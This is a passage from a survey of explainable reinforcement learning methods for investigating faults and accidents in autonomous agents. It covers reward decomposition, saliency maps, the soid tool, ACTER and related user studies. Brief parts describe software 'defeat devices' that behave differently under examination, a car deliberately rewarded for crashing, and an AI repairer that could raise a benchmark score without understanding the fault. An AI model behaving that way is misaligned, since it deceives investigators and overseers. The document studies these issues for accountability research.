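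An algorithm has to work out from the record what went wrong. It gets the policy and a simulator, so it can check whether the actions the policy would choose are likely to have led to the recorded events. This is easiest when the same action always has the same result. If results vary by chance, or if the fault comes and goes, a strange event may be due to either a fault or chance. Natan and colleagues also note that some records may be missing, which researchers can imitate by hiding parts of the runs.

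The benchmark could help distinguish a bad decision from a good one that the machinery failed to carry out, a difference that would matter to both a shuttle manufacturer and its brake supplier. But every fault in the set is in the execution, not in the policy's own choices, so an algorithm could get a perfect score and still be unable to recognise a bad decision.

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (August 2026), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues propose to judge an explanation method by whether it helps someone repair a broken agent. A language model that writes and runs code, such as Claude Opus 4.8, would do the repairs instead of a person. The paper presents a plan and hypotheses but no results.

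In each test, the model would get a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly to check its guesses. The score is based on P, the agent's performance at its task:

score = (P after repair − P when broken) / (P of the unbroken agent − P when broken)

The researchers then limit the result to between 0 and 1. If the broken agent earns 20 points, the unbroken one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair has recovered 60 of the 80 lost points, and the score is 0.75. A capable model might fix the agent without an explanation, so the researchers also have it try without one. If it scores 0.60 that way, they credit the explanation with only the remaining 0.15. In another comparison, they give the model a plain description of the fault to see how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

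The planned faults include several that break no rule. In one, an agent in a treasure hunt has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, so it settles for small treasures nearby. In another, a controller that learned to cool a data centre in summer has to run it in winter, though its code contains no errors. The standard is performance at the task, so nobody has to list the bad decisions. The drawback is that the model could raise the score by retraining the agent without understanding or explaining the fault. That would satisfy a developer, but an accident inquiry would have no cause to report.

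Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will make repairs worse, because a true but irrelevant symptom can lead the model to pursue the wrong cause. They also expect that a method that doesn't help the model probably won't help a person. That is doubtful for pictures and video, because they acknowledge that people read these differently from the way models read text. The model would also have the source code, the agent's internal settings and the means to retrain the agent, none of which an untrained investigator is likely to have or know how to use.

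The researchers want to compare the model's verdicts with those of about 12 human readers before treating the benchmark as more than a filter. These readers would know software engineering, so the comparison would still not show which explanations help people without technical training.

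## Explanations that show what the system predicted, valued or learned

The game players who searched for planted bugs all used a tree of predicted futures. Such a tree can reveal an impossible prediction, but not what in training led the agent to make it. Other kinds of explanation show what the agent valued, which inputs affected it or which past cases it drew on, and each suits a different question about fault.

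### One decision or the whole policy

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning don't agree on how to classify its methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and how. A method can explain the agent's whole policy, one sequence of events, or one action in one situation. A method that explains the whole policy might train a readable set of rules to imitate an unreadable neural network, or pick out samples of the agent's behaviour.

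Other surveys call an explanation of one action "local" and an explanation of the whole policy "global". They also distinguish intrinsic explanations, where people can read the policy itself, from post-hoc explanations, made after training. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the policy, so it can be wrong even when the policy works well.

An inquiry into a single event needs a local explanation, which accounts for one particular decision. In the shuttle's case, it would explain why the shuttle kept its speed beside the parked van, given what its sensors had detected by then. A summary of the shuttle's usual driving might show that it normally slows for parked vans, but would not explain why it failed to slow for this one. The reviewer still has to choose which decision to explain, because a local method can explain the late braking as easily as the earlier choice of speed.

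Policy-level explanations are useful when the reviewer asks whether the decision was a one-off. *BXRL* (2026) proposes explaining an intermediate level that it calls behaviour, a recurring pattern in what an agent does. "Keeps its speed past parked vans" would be one such pattern, and a regulator considering a recall would care more about the pattern than about a single instance. The paper acknowledges that it is still unclear whether such explanations help people.

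### Search trees and intended outcomes

The strategy-game agent that Lam and colleagues studied looked two rounds ahead. At each decision it considered 20 purchases and 10 replies by the opponent, then five purchases and three replies in the following round, for up to 3,000 futures (20 × 10 × 5 × 3). It chose the purchase with the best result, assuming the opponent would reply as well as possible.

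The search tree shows part of that calculation, so reviewers don't have to reconstruct the agent's reasons afterwards. They can check the steps using only the rules of the game. For example, players can buy troops for only one of two lanes in each round, so if both buy in the top lane, their choices can't affect the bottom one. Lam and colleagues found that the agent had predicted different numbers of marines in the bottom lane for two such futures.

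A tree can help show whether the agent predicted the harm. If the shuttle planned this way, a reviewer could look for a branch in which a pedestrian steps out and see how likely or harmful the software rated that event. But the game agent predicted only one result for each pair of moves, even though the damage in a fight was partly random. A reviewer who treats that result as certain may blame the agent for bad luck. Many agents don't plan at all. Their networks choose an action directly from the situation, so there is no tree to inspect.

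For agents that don't plan, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, propose recording what the agent expects while it learns. Such agents often learn a value for each action, which is the total future reward they expect after taking it. The method also keeps a "belief map", a running estimate of how often each later situation will follow. Each training step updates the value and the map by matching rules, so that

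Q(s, a) = sum over all later steps of (expected visits × reward),

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s. The map therefore accounts for the whole value. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of hands. The second agent's map showed that it expected to go over 21 too often if it took another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early.

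In the shuttle's case, the map could show the software's predicted rate of meeting a pedestrian after keeping its speed. A reviewer could then compare it with the true rate of two in 1,000.

The developer has to collect the map of the agent's expected route during training, because nobody can work out that route from the agent's values afterwards. Yau and colleagues prove this with a small example in which two routes each earn a total reward of 2. The agent's value at the start is 2 whichever route it expects to take. After an accident, an investigator could still run the policy forward in a simulator, but that shows what the agent would do now, which may differ from what it learned to expect.

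The proof that the map matches the value covers only agents that store their values in a table. With neural networks, a second network has to estimate the map, and its estimate can be wrong. Yau and colleagues warn that an incorrect map could lead people to hold the wrong party accountable. A real shuttle would almost certainly use neural networks, so its reviewer could not rely on the proof.

### Splitting an action's value into parts

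Reward decomposition divides the value of an action among the kinds of reward that the developer defined:

Q(s, a) = Q_safety(s, a) + Q_speed(s, a) + Q_comfort(s, a).

The reviewer sees a bar for each part and can compare the bars for two actions. Suppose the shuttle's developer set the penalty for a collision at 1,000 points. The true risk per pass is 0.001 at full speed and 0.0001 if the shuttle slows, so the safety parts should be −1.0 and −0.1. The other figures below are invented. Shuttle A estimates the risk correctly, and shuttle B predicts that pedestrians will almost never step out.

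| Part of the value | A keeps speed | A slows | B keeps speed | B slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speed | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Both shuttles keep their speed and would look identical on video. The bars show that A predicted the danger but kept its speed because its developer gave more weight to the time saved than to the extra risk. Any argument about A is therefore about how much delay is justified to avoid a collision. B's prediction was faulty, and changing the balance between speed and safety would hardly affect its choice.

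Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions by a game-playing agent before seeing it, and at the end described how the agent made its choices. Each participant saw reward bars, saliency maps (coloured pictures of the inputs that mattered most), both or neither. Only the group with both wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005).

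The bars did reveal a fault in the agent's predictions. In many cases, the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to a training method that learns from the agent's own exploratory moves, including bad ones. The fault was not visible in the agent's play, because the trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. Eight participants described the fault, and all eight had seen the bars. If roughly half of the participants saw the bars, only about one in eight of those who saw them described the fault.

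Reward bars can mislead because each bar shows only an estimate. B's safety bar is short because B's prediction is wrong, so a reviewer who takes it to mean there is little danger is relying on the faulty prediction. The estimates also depend on predictions about the agent's later decisions. A's estimate of −1.0 assumes that it will brake if someone appears, so a change to the emergency software could make an early choice look better or worse. The developer also chooses the categories, and could make the safety bars look better by putting near misses under "comfort", without changing how the shuttle drives.

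### Saliency maps

To make one kind of saliency map, a researcher changes a single thing in the input, runs the network again and measures how far the output moves:

importance of x = |Q(s, a) − Q(s with x changed, a)|.

Anderson and colleagues made changes such as removing a tank or turning an ally into an enemy, and showed larger effects in brighter colours. An investigator with the shuttle's software could delete the van from the recorded camera image and check whether the value the software assigns to keeping speed changes. If it doesn't, the software probably didn't account for the blocked view, which a reviewer could fairly consider a fault.

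A bright patch is much harder to interpret than a missing one, because it shows that something mattered but not why. The shuttle that slowed because it mistook an advertisement on the side of the van for a stop sign would produce a bright patch there, and a reviewer would naturally conclude that it had slowed for the van.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people in a Pac-Man experiment could match saliency maps to the scenes they came from. This shows that the maps contain information about the scene, but a person could match every map correctly and still not know why the agent made a particular move.

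Saliency maps may help more with changes in behaviour. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, 15 participants noticed that the agent acted differently when it was close to dying, and ten of them had seen the maps.

### Summaries of typical behaviour

A policy summary is usually a short set of video clips. The HIGHLIGHTS method picks the moments when the choice of action makes the biggest difference to the agent's expected reward. This works well for quickly showing someone an unfamiliar agent, but it could hide the shuttle's most important decision. Beside the van, shuttle A's two options differ by 0.8 points. Once the pedestrian has appeared, braking and swerving differ by 0.10 in the chance of a collision, or 100 points. A summary made this way would show emergencies and leave out the approach to the van.

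*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared the two methods by asking people which rewards an agent preferred. Reward decomposition helped in both Pac-Man and a motorway-driving simulation. The clips helped only in Pac-Man, and people given both did no better overall than those given decomposition alone. Clips of a car driving may not show which rewards it prefers, since a car that prefers safety and one that prefers the right-hand lane can behave the same for long periods.

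A reviewer with a specific suspicion would do better to choose which clips to watch. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool for searching recorded behaviour. The user picks a starting situation, an ending situation and a condition from menus, and the tool plays the clips that match. For example, a user could search for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, finishes in lane 4, and stays behind a car throughout.

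Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 laypeople, gave them about ten minutes of training, and asked them to match queries with clips and written descriptions. Participants got about 90% right on four of the six questions, where guessing would give 25%. About nine in ten of their mistakes came from misunderstanding the extra condition or confusing being behind a car with being in front of one. In a second study, people looking for an agent's faults did better with the tool than with a fixed summary, but those participants already knew something about AI.

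A tool like this could show an investigator every recorded pass in which the shuttle met a parked van and kept its speed. It would establish whether the shuttle regularly did this, but not why. If the company supplied the library of recordings, the investigator would also need to know which ones the company had left out.

### Tracing a decision to past cases

Doctors and judges often justify a decision by pointing to similar cases, and Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that decides in a comparable way. It learns entirely from a stored set of past decisions and their results, which they call the decision corpus. For each new decision:

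1. A neural network turns every past case, and each action now under consideration, into a list of numbers. Training arranges these lists so that a simple weighted sum predicts how well a case turned out.
2. For each possible action, the agent finds a small group of past cases that it can mix to reproduce the present one. The weights in the mixture add up to 1.
3. It mixes the results of those cases in the same proportions to estimate how the action will turn out.
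4. It rejects any action that the past cases can't reproduce closely enough, and takes the best of the rest.

Suppose a system represents a possible treatment as a weighted mix of three patients' cases, with weights of 0.6 for patient A, 0.3 for patient B and 0.1 for patient C. Their results scored 10, 8 and −50, so the system estimates the treatment's value as 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × (−50) = 3.4. A doctor reviewing the decision can open the three files and ask whether patient C's bad result should have counted for more.

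The agent decides from these cases, so the explanation doesn't have to be a later guess. The mismatch in step 4, called the corpus residual, is also useful to an inquiry, because a large one means the agent was acting outside its experience. But the network determines which cases count as similar, and a doctor who finds that the three patients have little in common can't easily find out why it grouped them. Sun and colleagues also use "accountability" to mean that a decision has a supporting basis, which it can have even when no person or company has to answer for it.

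*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces an agent's decisions to mistakes it made in training. A simulated car learned to drive a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It stored its values in a table, and the researchers logged every update. They marked an update as a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. They could then replay the log without some of those updates and calculate exactly what the table would have contained.

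With the complete log, the car reached its destination from 33 of 40 starting positions. It failed from all 40 when the researchers removed the bad experiences from the last 1,200 training runs, and also when they kept those experiences but removed the penalties.

To explain a decision, the method looks for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal would change it. In one case, the car steered left and braked when it could have accelerated straight ahead. It scored braking and steering 6.14 points higher than accelerating. In training run 435, it had accelerated straight ahead in the same situation and left the road. Without that experience, accelerating scored 1.49 points higher. If the researchers kept the event but removed its penalty, braking and steering still scored higher, but by only 0.48 points, so the penalty accounted for most of the original difference. Irfan and colleagues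 could reverse 46 of the 47 decisions they examined in this way, usually by changing one or two experiences.

The car avoided going straight because it had once driven off the road there, which is a precise explanation that anyone can understand. The method explains why a car avoided a mistake, so it is less helpful after an accident, when an inquiry has to explain why a vehicle made one. If the shuttle kept its speed because nobody had ever stepped out from behind a van in its training, the log would contain no relevant experience, and an investigator would have to notice that it was missing.

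Some of the 46 reversals may also have been easy to produce. On the full route, the car's two best options often had almost equal values, with a typical gap of 0.009 points, so a small change could reverse the choice. The researchers took the decisions they examined from runs in which the altered versions failed, so most came from situations that the successful car rarely met. Irfan and colleagues also note that editing an old log isn't the same as retraining, since a car with different experiences would have explored differently. The exact calculation works only for an agent that stores its values in a table, and a neural network would need approximations.

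### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four explanation methods on the same task. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a game situation with an explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Each person answered four questions per method, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

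| What participants saw | Correct | Correct when confident | Rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants clearly did better than guessing for every goal only when they had the video. With it, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right, compared with five to nine for each of the other methods. About five in 100 would do that by guessing. Seeing the expected rewards mainly helped people recognise the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards.

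Saliency maps misled participants, whose most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the agent cared about the highlighted objects for the same reasons they themselves would.

Participants were also overconfident. They felt confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only about 38% of those were right, compared with about 35% of all answers. When given the description of the next action, participants who felt very confident were right 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An investigator would therefore learn very little from how confident such a reviewer felt.

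The comparison has some weaknesses. Both of the better methods came from Towers's own earlier research and were designed to explain an agent's future, which suits a test about goals. The participants took about 14 minutes in total, some said the task or the explanations were confusing, and the researchers included no attention checks after the introductory questions. More time helped only modestly within the study, and participants' backgrounds, including their knowledge of AI, predicted little of the difference in their scores. A paid investigator with a day to spend might still do better.

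Accident investigators also usually know what goal the developer set. They more often ask why an agent with a sensible goal made a bad decision, which this study didn't test.

### Recognising an unsafe agent

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety-related explanation method on a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The method estimates each action's future reward and future risk of breaking a safety rule. It adds these estimates to a graph of the whole policy, in which each node is a group of similar situations and each arrow is an action.

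The researchers divided 270 people, a mix of students and online participants, into nine groups of 30. Each group saw the two numbers for particular risky moments, the graph without the numbers, or both. Everyone reviewed an agent under attack, first without protection and then with a safety mechanism. In the attack, an opponent sometimes replaced the agent's actions with harmful ones. Participants had to say what the agent would probably do in a risky situation, why it chose an action, and whether it would succeed.

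| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agent | Correct, protected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward at particular moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph of the policy | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph helped, but adding risk figures to it made no difference for the unprotected agent, the one an accident investigator would most need to understand. The improvement for the protected agent is small and somewhat uncertain. The paper reports a graph-only result of 73.7%, but its breakdown of that result by safety mechanism averages 64.5%, so one of its numbers is probably wrong.

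Participants also had to say which of two agents was safer, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Averaged over three safety mechanisms, 70% chose correctly with the numbers alone, 84% with the graph and 81% with both. With one mechanism, only 40% of those who saw the numbers alone chose correctly, though about half of that group reported high confidence.

These scores don't show that the explanations revealed the danger, because participants had already watched the unprotected agent fail and the protected one succeed, and every group received an explanation. Shefin and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs influenced people's choices by showing how each run ended. An investigator also knows the outcome, but isn't trying to guess it.

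The graphs were often inaccurate too. They correctly predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions when it was not under attack, 42.8% when it was, and about a third when it had a safety mechanism. Yet participants gave their best answers about the agents with the safety mechanism. People can evidently score well on questions about an agent while using a graph that gets most of its actions wrong.

### Why ratings can't replace a test

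In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated their understanding almost equally after seeing a video (3.56) and after reading a description of the next action (3.50), but they gave nearly twice as many correct answers with the video. They rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, although it came second for accuracy. The video ranked first on both measures, but a buyer who relied on the ratings would have thought the description almost as good. People may well have mistaken the ease of reading the description for understanding the agent.

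Researchers still use such ratings as evidence. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked participants whether its explanations had helped them understand what the agents were doing, and one type scored 4.63 out of 5. That score shows people liked the explanation, which matters if someone has to use it every day, but it can't show they understood the agents correctly. Many papers don't ask people at all. Towers and colleagues cite a survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74.

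Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring what an explanation enables people to do. For finding and investigating faults, they propose these tests:

- **Next action.** The participant predicts what the agent will do. This is easy to score, but may be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a task with hundreds of steps.
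- **Goal.** The participant picks the agent's goal from a list, as in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal.
- **Sub-goal.** The participant says what the agent is trying to do over the next few steps. This suits long tasks, but there is no agreed way to establish the correct answer.
- **Changed situation.** The participant says what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise.
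- **Time taken.** Researchers record how long each answer takes, which is easy but gives very noisy results.

Some studies combine such a test with a rating. *ReShap* (2026) asks people to work out an agent's next action from a readable version of its policy and separately to rate how much they trust the agent's decisions.

None of the five tests involves judging whether the agent did anything wrong. A reviewer could predict every move of a shuttle that never slows for parked vans and still think it drives well.

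## Explanations that show what would have happened otherwise

Investigators often ask counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a case if something had been different. The but-for test is one example. When an explanation covers only an agent's predictions or values, reviewers have to work out the answer themselves. Some newer tools provide the answer by analysing the agent's program or running a simulation with something changed.

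### Different situation, different action, different outcome

Would the shuttle have slowed if it had detected someone on the pavement before it reached the van? This question is about how the policy acts in a different situation. To answer it, an investigator needs the shuttle's software and a changed input, but no knowledge of how pedestrians behave.

Whether the pedestrian would have escaped if the shuttle had slowed can't be determined from the software alone, because the result also depends on the brakes, the road and the pedestrian. Even with every probability known, the answer for the shuttle could only be narrowed to a range from 0.90 to 1.

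To find a change that would have avoided the collision, the investigator has to search through the possibilities, and will usually find several. A slower approach, a swerve, or a van parked somewhere else might each have saved the pedestrian.

People can easily answer the wrong one of these questions without noticing. If a lawyer asks whether slowing would have prevented the injury, the manufacturer may reply that its software always slows for pedestrians it can see. That may be true, but it describes what the software does in a different situation, so the lawyer still doesn't know whether slowing would have prevented this injury.

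### Questioning a program

Lawyers find out why a human driver acted by asking questions, and each answer suggests the next question. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2024), in *‘Put the Car on the Stand’*, built a tool called soid that lets an investigator do something similar with a program. The name is short for "SMT-based Oracle for Investigating Decisions", where SMT is a kind of automated logical reasoning. An investigation with soid goes like this:

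1. The investigator picks a moment from the program's log. The log becomes a list of equations that describe what the car perceived, such as "the other car's position is 1.376" and "its signal is right".
2. The investigator changes or loosens some of the equations. For example, the position might become 1.250, or anything from 1.0 to 1.5.
3. The investigator names a behaviour, such as moving into the junction, and asks whether the car *would* have done it in all of these situations or *might* have done it in at least one.
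4. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of the values left open. It follows every branch that those values allow and writes the result as a logical formula.
5. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a formula can be true, gives the answer. If the car would not always have acted as described, the solver supplies a situation in which it acts differently. If the car might have acted that way, the solver supplies a situation in which it does.
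6. The investigator adds the answer to the findings, then asks another question or stops.

In logical notation, let φ describe the situations under consideration, F the one that really occurred, Π what the program does and β the behaviour in question. A "would" question asks whether

(φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β

holds for every possible set of values. A "might" question asks whether φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β holds for at least one. The term ¬F excludes the real event, so the solver can't use what actually happened as its example.

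The answers from soid are proofs about the program, so they can show that the car would have waited in every situation within the stated limits, not just in the fifty that somebody tried in a test drive.

### Three cars that crashed in the same way

Judson and colleagues tried soid on a simulated crash at a junction. A self-driving car detected that another car was signalling a right turn and moved into the junction, but the other car went straight on and they collided. The researchers consider the self-driving car culpable because it lacked the right of way. They wanted to find out how culpable it was, since the law usually punishes deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm.

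Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car by trial and error. The "standard" version lost many points for crashing and gained some for speed. The "impatient" one gained points only for speed. The "pathological" one gained many points for crashing and a few for speed, as a car built for insurance fraud might. All three moved into the junction and crashed. The researchers point out that the standard and pathological cars could give the same explanation in words, that moving was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. A reviewer who relied on that explanation could not tell which of the two had been rewarded for crashing.

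They used two questions to separate the cars. Could a different turn signal have led the car to stay where it was? And if it had arrived first, with the other car not signalling, would it have waited, perhaps to lure the other car into its path? The standard car should give the answers yes and no, the impatient car no and no, and the pathological car no and yes. Judson and colleagues report these results from the tool:

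| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car's signal? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the signal, with the other car anywhere in a set range of positions? | No | Yes | No |

The answers distinguish the three cars, but the last test is less strict than the question about luring. It shows that the pathological car stays still in at least one of the situations, not that it waits whenever it arrives first. Before accusing anyone of building a car that lures others, an investigator would have to examine the example the solver returned or ask the solver a narrower question.

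Judson and colleagues ask whether the car's decisions fit a purpose, which doesn't require showing that the program has intentions. Courts similarly infer a defendant's purpose from the facts, because nobody can replay the defendant's thoughts. Judson and colleagues leave it to lawmakers to decide whether a company should answer for a purpose that emerged from its training method.

The investigator doesn't have to write any logic. On a web page made for the driving example, they choose the moment with a slider and use menus to change the other cars and select the behaviour to ask about. Most answers took less than 20 seconds. Questions that covered a range of positions took between two and five minutes, because the program had more branches to follow. The evaluation measured these times and checked whether the answers distinguished the cars, but it didn't test whether people without technical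 training would think of the right questions.

### What soid can and cannot examine

soid examines the whole program, including the code around the learned part. In a second example, a program estimated a person's risk of diabetes from their height and weight, among other things. It expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so it calculated far too low a body-mass index (BMI) and classed a high-risk person as low-risk. The learned part of the program was correct, and someone who examined only that part would have found nothing wrong. The researchers asked whether any weight would have led to a high-risk result, and soid found one in about four seconds.

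That answer can expose the fault to someone who understands bodies but not software. A person who is 70 inches tall and weighs 250 pounds has a BMI of about 36, but the program would calculate 250 / 70², or about 0.05. For the program to calculate a BMI of 30, this person would have to weigh 147,000 pounds. A nurse who saw that weight in the solver's example would know at once that something was wrong with the units.

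The guarantees depend on several conditions, which Judson and colleagues state openly:

- **The code.** Whoever controls the agent has to hand over the program.
- **The log.** The log must be authentic, and the program must be the one that ran on the day. The paper mentions "defeat devices", software that behaves differently under examination, as one way this could fail.
- **Chance.** The program must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same decision.
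- **Learned components.** The tool doesn't support deep neural networks, on which many modern agents rely.
- **The world.** The tool has no model of the surroundings. Everything outside the car stays frozen from the chosen moment, so soid can prove what the car would have decided but not what would have happened next.

Because soid doesn't support neural networks, it probably can't be used on the shuttle or most similar vehicles for now. The first two conditions also weaken the paper's claim that, as a witness, "while the human can lie, the car cannot", because the company that supplies the code and the log can lie. If it did, soid would give rigorous answers about the wrong program.

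Having no model of the world is partly an advantage, because it leaves the two sides no simulator to argue about. But it also lets an investigator ask about situations that could never have arisen. Judson and colleagues compare this to waving "a magic wand", and trust the investigator to choose sensible situations.

### Actions that would have averted the failure

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) explains why counterfactuals that describe impossible situations can mislead. Suppose a car crashes into the vehicle ahead while another vehicle is in the left lane. Someone who changes only the final situation might conclude that the car would have avoided the crash in either the left or the right lane, even though it could have moved only to the right. A reviewer has to look at the moments before the crash to find that out.

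ACTER therefore looks for a different sequence of actions. It goes back a fixed number of steps from the failure and tries variations on what the agent did. A sequence qualifies only if it would have avoided the failure with everything outside the agent's control, such as the weather, as it was in the original run. ACTER then compares the qualifying sequences on four measures:

- how close the new actions are to the old ones
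- how few actions change
- how recent the changes are
- how often the new sequence would still avoid failure if outside conditions varied

The search method imitates evolution. It starts with random variations on the original sequence, combines and mutates the better ones, and repeats. It keeps any sequence that no other sequence beats on every measure, so the reviewer usually gets a few options.

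Suppose the shuttle could have saved this pedestrian by either slowing or swerving, each of which changes one action. Slowing would work in 95% of encounters and swerving in 60%, but swerving changes a more recent action. Neither is better on both counts, so ACTER could return both, and the reviewer would have to decide whether reliability or recency matters more.

The preference for recent changes comes from research on how people imagine alternatives, and it suits an explanation meant to feel natural. In an accident inquiry it could do harm, because it favours the last-moment decision that untrained reviewers already tend to focus on. The number of steps searched also matters, because a search that goes back only to the moment when the pedestrian appeared can't find the earlier decision.

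In a simulated motorway task, ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of 247 crashes. The best of five simpler methods, which picked out one important moment and tried random alternatives there, did so for 53%. When the other traffic behaved differently, ACTER's sequences still avoided a crash 85% of the time on average. In a second task, growing a simulated tomato plant, ACTER found a sequence that would have saved each of 62 dead plants in the original weather. But its score for how well those sequences worked when the weather changed was 0.0, the same as for every simpler method that found any such sequence. The paper nevertheless reports that ACTER did best on this measure in both tasks.

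Gajcin and Dusparic also tested the explanations on 60 people recruited online. Participants first studied ten simulated crashes with explanations. Half the participants saw which earlier action to change and what to replace it with, and the other half saw only which action to change. They all then judged nine new crashes, each with only one correct solution, without explanations.

The fuller explanations made no difference to accuracy. Participants who had seen them identified the action to change in 42.6% of cases, against 42.2% for the others, and found the right replacement in 17.0%, against 18.5%. But they reported more confidence in their understanding (p = 0.034) and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. Those differences are uncertain, because the researchers compared eight ratings and none of the differences would pass a strict correction for that many comparisons.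 Even so, a reviewer who feels more confident without being more accurate is a danger in an inquiry, and Gajcin and Dusparic call the finding worrying.

The study tested whether people could learn from past crashes and apply the lesson to new ones. An investigator normally has an explanation of the accident under review, which should make the job easier. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from its results whether either kind helped.

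### Showing the alternative

Some agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. A reviewer can give the model the action the agent took and the one the reviewer would have preferred, then compare the two predicted futures. This makes the alternative much easier to grasp than a table of probabilities does.

A pair of pictures can also be very misleading when chance affects the outcome. In 20 encounters with a pedestrian, a shuttle that kept its speed and swerved would hit the pedestrian in about eight. The manufacturer's lawyer could show one of those eight collisions beside the real one, and the pedestrian's lawyer could show one of the twelve escapes. Both clips would come from the same simulator, with nothing altered. A fair display would show all 20 encounters, or at least give the number of collisions and escapes.

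Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that seeing what would have followed from the preferred action doesn't explain why the agent chose something else. They therefore trained a second network to predict backwards. Given the preferred action and the situation it would have produced, this network generates a picture of what the world should have looked like beforehand for the agent to choose that action. If a warehouse robot ignores a pallet, for instance, the picture might show the same pallet in a different colour.

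The researchers tested these pictures on 70 people aged 19 to 73. Participants watched agents try to make coffee in a simple computer game. The recipes were invented and used ingredients such as lava, so that common sense about coffee would not help. The researchers had changed something in each of four scenes, and the agent did its task badly or failed. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, which gave them a one in 16 chance of guessing correctly. All of them saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot.

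| What the researchers changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an object it needed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large improvement in accuracy for people who were not AI experts, and they took no longer to answer. Unlike the participants in the ACTER study, they had an explanation of the case they were judging. Singh and colleagues also compared answers given with and without the pictures, whereas both groups in the ACTER study received explanations. Either difference could explain much of the difference in results.

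The task also suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one unchanging scene so that any change would confuse it. The generated picture therefore showed roughly the training scene, and participants could find the answer by comparing two images. With an agent trained on thousands of streets, there would be no single training scene for the picture to show.

The scene with the unneeded object was the most revealing for a fault investigation. An agent that fails because something irrelevant is missing has learned to rely on the wrong thing, like the shuttle that slowed for an advertisement. Nearly three quarters of participants missed this even with the pictures. Without the pictures, fewer people were right than would be expected from guessing, probably because they looked for something the recipe needed.

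Participants only had to say what had changed in the scene, not whether the agent should have handled the change, which a reviewer looking for fault needs to know. Those who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the agent, although they had watched it perform badly four times. Better understanding why it failed might reasonably have made them trust it less.

### Rerunning traffic a hundred times

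When several vehicles respond to one another, there may be no single change that accounts for what a car did. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called CEMA for such cases. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA goes back to a point before the lane change and simulates what could have happened from there, 100 times in the paper's tests. The other vehicles' destinations and routes vary between simulations, so the car changes lanes in some and not in others.

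CEMA then looks for two kinds of reason. To find out what the lane change was for, it compares the average results with and without it:

effect on each result = average when the car changed lanes − average when it did not.

The results include travel time, collisions and how sharply the car accelerated. CEMA identifies what prompted the lane change by using a simple statistical model to find which actions by other vehicles best predict it. In one scene, another vehicle had cut in ahead and begun slowing for a right turn. CEMA explained that changing lanes would save time because the vehicle ahead would be slower. When asked what would have happened if that vehicle had not cut in, CEMA answered that the car would have gone straight on.

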